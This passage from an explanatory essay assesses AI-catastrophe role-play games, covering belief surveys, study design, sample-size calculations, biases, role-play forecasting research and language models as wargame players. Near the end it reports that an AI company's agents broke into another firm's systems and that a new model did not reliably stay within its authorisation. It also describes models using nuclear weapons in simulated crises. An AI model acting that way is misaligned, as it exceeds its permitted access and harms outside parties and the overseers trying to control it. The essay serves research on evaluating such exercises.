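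Sentient Futures adapted the AI 2027 exercise for animal advocates, who came with strategies they could test. In September 2025, it brought 19 leaders of the animal movement together in Warsaw for a three-hour, four-round game. The story began in January 2029, when China introduced an AI-run system for raising caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. Advocates launched massive campaigns against it in several African regions, but these had little effect on consumers because the chicken was cheap and easy to get. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked until the company had AGI and no longer needed them, and the US government ordered it to fire them.

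Afterwards, one participant concluded that the movement's normal strategies had become completely ineffective and that time was running out to influence the future for animals. Another said that the animal groups had arrived badly underprepared, and that such games might be useful for testing strategies once the movement had developed some. The second comment is probably more reliable, because the designers had compressed the story into four rounds, which gave the campaigns little time to work. All the players also came from the animal movement, including those who represented governments and meat producers, so the game partly shows how advocates imagine their opponents.

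One participant found it striking that both animal versions ended in escalation between the United States and China. That is less striking given that the organisers adapted both versions from an exercise about a race between the two countries. Sentient Futures says the results aren't a prediction, and that next time it would make players spend more of their actions on animals.

A few of the lessons hold up even if one doesn't expect AGI by 2029. During the game, major funders stopped supporting animal rights groups, and the US government revoked or froze the charitable status of some organisations. A real group can work out this week how many months it could operate if that happened.

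### What surveys have measured

No before-and-after survey of players of an AI catastrophe game seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026, though a small one would be easy to miss. *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) is the closest study of a game, and it describes a party game about the flaws of image generators. Ten groups of three played six seven-minute rounds. Players answered seven open questions before and after, and the researchers scored each answer as accurate (1), no clear understanding (0) or flawed (−1). This scoring is worth copying because a player who goes from having no idea to holding a wrong one loses a point, whereas a survey of attitudes might count the same player as newly engaged.

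The best recent figures on catastrophic risk come from a talk. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event where Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, followed by 13 minutes for the audience. People chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies go largely unimpeded.

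Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most didn't change their estimate, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

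Kestin and Soares calculate that the split between rises and falls is 3,734 times more likely under the best-fitting explanation than if people had been equally likely to move either way. That is good evidence that the event changed people's answers, but it doesn't show whether the arguments persuaded them or they felt awkward about disagreeing with a speaker they had just spent an hour with. The survey had no comparison group or later follow-up.

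This result gives game organisers a minimum to aim for, since a game that raises players' estimates by six points over an afternoon has only matched an hour-long lecture. The lecture audience also became more confident, whereas the facilitators of Intelligence Rising report that players arrive fairly sure about the future of AI and leave with more respect for the uncertainty. Talks may make people surer and games less sure, but nobody has put the same questions to both audiences.

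Studies of climate role-play have much larger samples. In World Climate, players act as delegates to the UN climate negotiations, and the facilitator enters their pledges into a computer model that estimates the resulting warming. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Juliette Rooney-Varga and colleagues, 2018) analysed surveys from more than 2,000 participants in 39 sessions across eight countries. Afterwards, players knew more about climate change, felt more urgency and hope, and were keener to learn and act. Players whose sense of urgency grew also tended to want to do more, but gains in knowledge were not linked to wanting to do more. Americans who opposed government regulation of markets gained as much as other players.

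This is decent evidence that a role-play session can influence people, including those an organiser might expect to resist, but it only partly applies to AI games. The surveys compared players with their own earlier answers, so they can't separate the effect of the role-play from the effects of the briefing, the model and the discussion around it. It is also easier to say you intend to act than to act. And World Climate uses a scientific model to show players what their pledges would do, while players in an AI game usually have only the facilitator's opinion.

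### Questions and comparison groups

A proper test needs at least two groups. One plays the game, and the other gets the same scenario, briefings, facilitator and number of hours but discusses the material without taking roles. If both groups' views change equally, the role-play added nothing and the organiser can skip it. A third group could read the material alone, which would show how much the discussion matters. The organiser has to assign people at random, since those who would choose the game over the discussion probably differ from the others to begin with.

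All players answer the same questions about a week before the session, right after it, and again three to six months later. The last round matters most for anyone who hopes to influence decisions, because a change in views that fades within a few months won't affect many decisions.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is a useful model for wording the survey. AI experts rated nine statements before and after a reading, on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. Some statements express concern about AI and others dismiss it, such as the claim that AGI is too distant to worry about. This mix lets the organiser notice when a respondent is agreeing with everything to be polite, because their answers will contradict each other.

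Agreement scales can't capture everything that the facilitators of Intelligence Rising believe they saw, so each claim needs its own question:

| Claimed change | What to ask | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about risk | The chance of an AI catastrophe by a stated year, with a lowest and highest plausible figure | The change in the estimate and in the width of the range |
| Humility about plans | Write a short plan for a government and give the chance that it works | The stated chance, and how many reactions by others the plan allows for |
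| Understanding of other actors | Why might China's government refuse this treaty? | A China specialist grades the answers without knowing who wrote them or when |
| Real decisions | Months later, what have you done differently at work? | Only things that somebody else could confirm |

The width of the range measures how uncertain a player is. A player who says 30% before and after the game, but whose range grows from 25–35% to 5–70%, has become much less certain.

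The organiser should also choose one main question in advance. With ten unrelated questions and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one shows a "significant" effect even if the game has no effect.

### How many players a test needs

Effects on different scales are easiest to compare in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Suppose the organiser wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, at the 5% threshold. The approximate number of people in each group is:

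2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5² = 63

The exact calculation gives 64. It assumes that each person's answer is independent of everyone else's, which is false for people who have just lived through the same nuclear war. If one room has a horrifying ending and another a happy one, everybody in each room moves together. The *within-group correlation* measures this resemblance, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). For groups of 12 and a correlation of 0.1, the organiser multiplies the sample by:

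1 + (12 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.1

So 64 people become about 135, or 12 full groups in each arm of the study. With a game and a discussion arm, that makes 24 sessions and 288 people. Nobody knows the real correlation for AI games, and it makes a big difference:

| Within-group correlation | People per arm | Groups of 12 per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 135 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 205 | 18 |

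Half a standard deviation is a fairly large effect. If players' estimates of catastrophe have a standard deviation of 25 points, it is 12.5 points, about as much as the Harvard newcomers' estimates moved. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 530 people, or 45 groups, in each arm if the correlation between players in the same group is 0.1. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising took almost four years to run 43 games.

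People also drop out. Of the 129 who answered the first Harvard survey, 40 didn't answer the second one that same evening. If a third of each group of 12 ignores the follow-up months later, eight remain. The multiplier falls to 1.7, because answers within a smaller group overlap less, and the organiser needs 109 answers per arm, or 14 groups. Two extra groups per arm therefore make up for the lost numbers, but they don't correct the bias if the people who stopped answering were the ones who had stopped caring.

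Accounting for players' answers from before the game can reduce the number of players a study needs. If people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, a study of independent individuals needs about 33 people per arm instead of 64. The saving would be smaller in a real game, because earlier answers don't predict which room will get the horrifying ending.

A single host is unlikely to run 24 sessions, but several organisations could share a scenario and a questionnaire, as with the test of playing time in the Berlin format. Using several facilitators would also help, because with only one, researchers can't distinguish the game's effect from the facilitator's.

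### Why answers can move without new evidence

People who come to a game about AI catastrophe have usually thought about it already. Before the Harvard talk, 93% of the matched respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so that measure could hardly rise. Their median estimate of the risk was in the 40–60% range, while AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Random assignment makes the comparison between two groups of volunteers fair, but we can learn little from it about people who attend because their boss told them to, such as civil servants. Sessions that a ministry or company runs for a whole department would be better for measuring how the game affects them.

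Players may also give answers that please the host, who has spent five hours entertaining them and obviously cares about AI risk. Anonymous forms help, and so does having a stranger send the follow-up. As a check, the organiser can ask about an unrelated danger, such as a large asteroid strike. If players leave the game more worried about asteroids, their answers probably reflect a gloomy mood or a wish to please. The organiser can also have half the groups answer before the debrief and half after, to see how much of the change comes from the facilitator's closing explanation.

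Imagination is harder to deal with, because players may be sincere. John Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked people before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Afterwards, they tended to think the victory they had imagined was more likely, even though they had learned nothing about the voters.

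*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Steven Sherman and colleagues, 1985) found that the effect can reverse. Students who imagined having an illness with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it. Those who struggled to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to.

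A game could make players overrate risks that are easy to picture, such as missile strikes on a data centre, and underrate those that are much harder to picture, such as a slow loss of human influence in which every step seems convenient. An organiser can check for this by asking players to estimate the risk from several routes to catastrophe separately, then seeing whether their estimates rise mainly for the one that happened in their own game.

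Organisers can run an even cleaner test with the dice, because neither the final safety roll in Intelligence Rising nor the opening roll in the AI 2027 exercise contains any information about real AI. Suppose that teams with equal odds deploy the same kind of system, and that the average risk estimate after the game is 30% among those whose roll succeeds and 45% among those whose roll fails. The dice caused that 15-point gap, so at least one group changed its estimate for no good reason. Organisers who already record the rolls can check for this effect by adding just one question to the exit form.

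## How far the results can be trusted

If a bad dice roll leaves a player more afraid of AI, the player has learned something false from the game. Readers of an after-action report can make the same mistake, because they usually see how the games ended but not the rolls and rulings that led there.

### Why a game is weak evidence

In Intelligence Rising, the same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote up the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators in this position steer stories, knowingly and unknowingly. The three are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and the team finds new facilitators through its professional networks. If all three believe that companies will move faster than regulators, that belief can shape the rules, the rulings and the findings without anyone noticing.

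The three facilitators also regularly told each other what they had learned, and had been doing so for four years by the time they wrote their separate answers for the study. This improved the game, but it means their recollections aren't independent. If one of them described a dramatic theft in 2021, the other two may have been quicker to see a pattern of thefts afterwards.

The players came from a narrow group too. Most were fairly young, educated and affluent, and they heard about the game by word of mouth among people interested in AI risk. It's hard to say which way this biases the results. People who worry about AI should be more willing than most to wait before deploying it, so their refusal to wait looks like especially strong evidence. But they have also heard many stories about races that end badly, and may enjoy acting one out.

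Games also reward action. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks lists a strong bias towards action among the faults of wargames with human players. The head of a real company can wait three months for test results, but a player who waits on the last turn never finds out whether the system worked. Players also face no real consequences if they cause a catastrophe.

These weaknesses are common in wargaming. The essay examines wargames described as analytic, meaning that they were designed like experiments. Most had too few control games, and their designers didn't properly account for bias or work out whether the results were statistically significant. According to the essay, separating all the influences on human players would take more games than even a well-funded programme could run.

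### Possibilities, gaps and probabilities

Organisers can reasonably reply that they use games to find sequences of events that could happen and gaps in existing plans, and that a single game can be enough for that. For example, if a group of former officials can't work out who has the authority to switch off a fleet of robots, repeating the game would add little.

Gaps in planning are the easiest results to check, because anyone can find out whether a plan exists without trusting the game. Claims that something is possible need more care, because a facilitator can allow something that nobody could do in reality. An organiser who thinks a game has uncovered a new route to catastrophe should write it out step by step and show it to people who weren't there. If the route includes a theft and a law that fails, for example, a network engineer could look for flaws in the theft and a former Senate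 aide could do the same for the law.

Avin and colleagues defend endings that seem to defy common sense. They cite DeWeerd (1974), who found that readers tend to reject predictions that differ from their own, yet accept the same events once they have happened. This is a fair reason not to dismiss an ending because it sounds silly, but it isn't a reason to believe one, since most silly-sounding predictions don't come true.

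Published claims don't always stick to possibilities and gaps:

| Published claim | What the games can support | Does the claim go further? |
|---|---|---|
| No team delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | A description of what players did | No |
| The US government needs plans for shutting down vulnerable machines (Smith and colleagues) | Players looked for such plans and couldn't find them | No, and officials can check it |
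| Governments should examine nationalisation early, to avoid improvising it later (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | A government might want to nationalise an AI company in a hurry | Hardly, since it only requires a possibility |
| Good futures "almost always require coordination" (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | Games with more coordination tended to end better under these rules | Yes, it treats endings of the game as futures |
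| Stolen AI secrets are among the most likely triggers of war late in an AI race (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | Players often stole secrets, and conflict sometimes followed | Yes, it ranks real dangers by likelihood |

The last two claims are reasonable opinions from people who have thought about AI races for years. The games may have helped them form those opinions, but didn't measure anything that would confirm them. A reader can catch this mistake by adding "in our games" to the claim. "In our games, good endings almost always required coordination" is a fair summary of the study, but it gives a minister much less reason to act than the same claim without the qualifier.

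Because the games explore only what is possible, they are less useful for decisions that depend on how likely an event is. For example, a ministry that can afford only one new programme may have to choose between protecting AI companies from theft and preparing for a blockade of Taiwan. Both events come up in Intelligence Rising, but the ministry would need other evidence, such as the history of industrial espionage, to decide which is more likely.

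### What no delays in 43 games would show

A short calculation gives the limits mentioned earlier on how often teams might delay. Suppose that one team in each of the 43 games faced the choice, that the teams decided independently and that each had the same probability *p* of delaying. The chance that none of them delayed is (1 − *p*)⁴³. The upper limit for *p*, at 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5%:

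(1 − *p*)⁴³ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/43) = 0.067

If players delayed more than 6.7% of the time, a run of 43 games without a delay would happen less than once in twenty attempts. Such a run would therefore put an upper limit of about 7% on the rate of delay. Dividing 3 by the number of games gives a quick estimate of this limit.

The true limit is higher, because the assumptions are too generous. Facilitators didn't offer the choice in every game, and for most games they have no form to check their memories against. If they forgot a single delay, the limit would rise to about 11%.

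The games weren't independent either, since the same three people ran them for players from overlapping social circles. Suppose each facilitator ran about 14 games, and those games were correlated at 0.1. As a rough estimate, using the earlier formula for players in the same room, the 43 games would then contain about as much information as 18 independent ones.

| Which games count | Highest plausible rate of delay |
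|---|---|
| All 43, if independent | 7% |
| Only the 17 with a form, if independent | 16% |
| All 43, with a correlation of 0.1 between games run by the same facilitator | 15% |
| All 43, with a correlation of 0.3 | 29% |

Nobody knows the real correlation, but "below 7%" is clearly too confident.

A more basic problem is that *p* describes only people like these players, in this game, when a facilitator offers them the choice in this way. Even if the head of the leading AI company had a 60% chance of waiting in the same situation, the 43 games could have gone exactly as they did, because that person wasn't playing. Another 400 games would give a much better estimate of what players do, but applying it to companies would still require evidence that people playing a role decide as the real holders of that role would.

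### When role-play has predicted real decisions

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, has tested how well role-play predicts decisions in real conflicts. He gave people descriptions of past disputes with the names disguised. Some used their own judgement to predict what the parties had decided, and game theorists used their expertise. Others, mostly students, acted out the dispute as the parties, and Green used the decision they reached as their forecast.

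*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared role-playing, game theorists' forecasts and unaided judgement on six disputes. The 933 role-players produced 158 forecasts, of which 64% were correct on average across the disputes. Game theorists got 37% right, and people using unaided judgement got 28% right.

Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, then left out a dispute in which the parties didn't interact and added three new ones. The figures below are percentages of correct forecasts:

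| Dispute | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker that wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A hostile bid for a US telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
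| Managers at a steel company, over an expensive investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee and her manager, over her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria, over water from the Euphrates in 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and hospital management, over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did best in all eight. If it were no better than asking game theorists, it would have a 1 in 256 chance of beating them every time. The result also surprised people. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and his colleague Scott Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and others how accurate they expected each method to be. The median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play.

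Green's results are encouraging for games in which students play leaders such as the president. The role-players had never run a steel company or governed Iraq, but they often reached the same decision as the people who did. The results also show the risk of playing a scenario only once. Single role-plays were wrong 38% of the time, but the most common outcome across all the role-plays of a dispute was right for seven of the eight disputes.

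Eight disputes are still a small sample, and Green chose ones he could easily get information about. After the first study, commentaries by Erev and colleagues and by Goodwin suggested that game theory may suit some kinds of conflict better than others. Green therefore chose the three new disputes to match kinds that game theorists had studied. The game theorists did better on these than on the earlier ones, with 39% correct, but role-players got 63%. Green found no sign that the experts had built formal models, so he tested the judgement of game theorists more than game theory itself.

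The participants also chose from a short list of possible decisions. For six of the eight disputes, the researchers wrote the list after the dispute was over, so they already knew which answer it had to include. Nobody writing such a list for an AI crisis in 2030 could be sure that it included the right answer.

Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, tried to answer other complaints from reviewers of the first study. They thought there were too few participants, and Armstrong replied that a survey of experts needs only 5 to 20 people. They also objected that Green gave some groups more time than others, and Armstrong answered that this helps to show whether time makes a difference. He also considered whether participants had behaved as the experimenters hoped, and argued from earlier research that people in experiments care more about looking good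 than about pleasing the experimenter.

These are sensible answers, but Armstrong wasn't a neutral judge. At least three of the disputes came from his own earlier research on role-play. He had also told Green, with the editor's permission, that the journal would publish the paper if Green responded reasonably to reviewers' substantive concerns. Armstrong thought it would be useful for someone who believes in game theory to repeat the work.

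Role-play can also be useful when most of the groups get the answer wrong. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. People using their own judgement put the chance that the contract would be cancelled at 12%, while the role-play estimate was 42%. The parties did cancel it. Anyone who saw the 42% estimate would have had good reason to prepare for cancellation, even though agreement still looked more likely.

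That evidence is only useful if people believe it. In one of Green's examples, executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, played the managers of competing firms in a newly opened market. They behaved so differently from what they had expected that the company ignored the exercise. One of its managers later said that the exercise had correctly predicted what happened, and that ignoring it had hurt the company. But this is one manager's memory of a success, and companies have little reason to talk about role-plays that misled them.

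Avin and colleagues cite later work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in support of their game. They claim only that role-play beats unaided judgement in certain situations, which is fair. But Green's disputes involved real parties with known aims and usually one decision, and no facilitator had to decide what an imaginary technology could do. A game of Intelligence Rising covers eight to twelve years, and each turn depends on the one before. If a story contains five uncertain decisions and players have an independent 62% chance of getting each one right, they get the whole story right 9% of the time. Green's results therefore support a game about one negotiation, such as the Berlin summit, more than a game that covers a decade.

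### Comparing the games with real events

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the technology tree they designed in 2020 was a surprisingly reasonable model of AI progress up to 2024. The game's fast pace also proved more accurate than the designers' forecasts. But neither success is much evidence that role-play works as a method, because the designers chose both the tree and the pace before anyone played, and they judged the accuracy themselves.

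The designers also list things the game got wrong. Its companies are giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but small startups have built many of the most innovative systems. They had expected a boom in AI products but hadn't specifically foreseen ChatGPT.

OpenAI has since held back some of its own AI development, which no team did at the end of Intelligence Rising. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Associated Press reported another pause in September. Later that month, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

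OpenAI's situation in this apparent counterexample was different from the one players face. Players on the final turn believe the first team to deploy may win everything. OpenAI had started releasing the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, only weeks before, so it still had a new product to sell. If a competitor released a better model in the meantime, OpenAI would lose some customers but could catch up later.

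OpenAI also had better evidence of danger than players usually do. Its own agents had attacked another company, and it had found a specific fault in the new model through testing. Players usually know only that their system might fail a dice roll. The attack may have given OpenAI legal and political reasons to be careful, so the decision doesn't show how much weight the company gives to safety alone.

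OpenAI's decisions more closely resemble the pauses that some teams agreed to earlier in the game, before anyone could build the most advanced AI. The decisions therefore don't contradict the finding that players never delayed at the end. They show that companies in a race sometimes hold back a product over safety, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't deny.

As of early October 2026, no AI company had publicly faced the choice that ends Intelligence Rising, but OpenAI's next steps will be informative. The pause will have changed something if OpenAI fixes the fault before releasing the model, but if a competitor's launch persuades it to release the model unchanged, its behavior will look much more like that of the game's players.

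A match between a game and later news is, by itself, weak evidence that the games can predict events. Players in the 43 games raced, paused, stole, cooperated and went to war, so almost anything that happens will resemble at least one game. A match counts as a successful forecast only if somebody wrote down beforehand which events the games made more likely and by when.

### Language models as players

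Language models can play hundreds of games in the time it takes to arrange one for people. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) presented *Snow Globe*, an early, publicly released program for running such games. Models play the characters and can propose any action, and a separate call to the model determines what happens. Earlier programs mostly had models choose actions from a menu.

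Hogan and Brennen tested the program on a crisis between two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, that both wanted the same province. They told each leader to be either a dove, who wanted to avoid war no matter what, or a hawk, who would start one if necessary. They ran each combination 20 times. Armed conflict broke out in 1 game with two doves, 4 games with a dove leading Azuristan and a hawk leading Crimsonia, and 14 games with two hawks.

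The gap between 1 and 14 is too large to be luck. But with only 20 games, the underlying rate for two hawks could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The result is also less surprising because the hawks' instructions mentioned starting a war. Hogan and Brennen warn against putting much trust in the raw probabilities.

More recent models have alarmed people more. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran simulated nuclear crises in 2026, and the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them, according to the War on the Rocks essay. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026), which probably describes the same simulations, reports that the researchers called Claude a "calculating hawk" and Gemini a "madman". Semafor adds that the results can't be extrapolated to the real world and that the scenarios were extreme, often with a government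 facing a first strike or annihilation. The researchers hadn't used the most capable versions of the models.

The essayists expected the same bloodshed when they ran their own crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. They tried three versions:

1. The models set their own goals. They avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations.
2. Red also got new tactical nuclear weapons. The models again found a way out, this time without demonstrations.
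3. Red got an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms. The models used nuclear weapons.

One explanation for escalation, from Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, is that models learn from texts full of threats and deterrence, with much less about how to calm a crisis. The new runs suggest that the game's objectives could matter more, but there were too few runs of each version to settle the question. Unlike Payne's game, the essayists' game also gave players no goals at the start and let them write their own moves, and nobody knows which difference mattered.

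A game with NATO officers supports the same conclusion. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 exercise in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defence attachés and other senior military representatives. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. As Russia, ChatGPT invented a legal claim to the area, cut energy exports and sent armed coast guard ships to block an inspection. The attachés recognised these tactics, and some of them split the allies over how to respond.

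Specialists on Russia, however, thought the AI was too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat and never overreacted. Wolfe gives the obvious explanation that the instructions penalised escalation. One set of models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, another did so after getting a new objective, and a third, with the penalty for escalating, never directly threatened to. The models and scenarios differed too, but organisers should still be very careful about what their instructions reward. This also applies to games with human players, who are told in Intelligence Rising that one team can win alone and then don't wait.

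More runs don't solve this problem. The War on the Rocks essay compares them to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer. If a model used nuclear weapons in 950 of 1,000 runs, we would know that model's rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, but we still wouldn't know how far a human president would differ from it. Some human biases cancel out across groups because people have different ones, but copies of one model share the same biases.

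The essayists recommend using several models from different companies, varying their instructions and comparing the results with something outside the models. Green's disputes seem well suited to that comparison because the real decisions are known, but his papers are online and may be in the models' training data. A fair test would need disputes that ended after the models were trained.

For now, models are most useful for trying out a game before people play it. An organiser could have four different models each play the last turn of Intelligence Rising 100 times under the usual rules and 100 times with a shared victory. If the models start to delay only when they can win together, the victory rule is worth testing with people. If the change makes no difference to the models, it might still affect people, and the trial will have taken only an evening of computing time.

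Panda and Reddie point out that games played only by models reveal more about models than about how people would fight a war. This is a drawback for most roles, but Panda and Reddie think the behaviour of models is worth studying in itself because leaders may increasingly rely on advice from models. The chance to learn about models could also make one an interesting choice to play the AI in the AI 2027 exercise. Its moves would still be weak evidence of what it would do outside the game, because a model told to play a misaligned AI is acting, as Adler was.

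### A checklist for after-action reports

A report can do badly on most of these points and still contain one gap in the government's plans that is worth checking.

1. Find the number behind the most striking claim. If the report says "most games", look for how many games and how many of them could have gone the other way.
2. Read the scenario and the rules before the findings. Cross out any finding that the organisers had already written into either.
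3. Look for a list of the facilitator's important rulings and the odds for each. Without one, treat the ending as partly the facilitator's opinion.
4. Check whether anyone who didn't design or run the game has read the original notes, including the parts that the report left out.
5. Find out when the organisers made their records. Notes from during the game are better than a form filled in that evening, and both are better than memories from three years ago.
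6. Ask how the players heard about the game, and which of the people they portrayed would say that they got it wrong.
7. Count separate groups. Ten groups of 12 who played the same scenario are better evidence than one conference game with 120 players, even though the number of player hours is the same.
8. Look for a result that the organisers didn't expect or didn't like. If there isn't one, they may not have been looking.
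9. If the report compares two kinds of game, check who decided which groups played which. Groups that chose for themselves may have differed from the start.
10. If language models played, look for the full instructions, the number of different models, and what happened when the organisers changed the objective.
11. Look for a dated prediction that could turn out to be wrong. If there isn't one, write your own from the report's main claim and ask the organisers whether they would stand by it.
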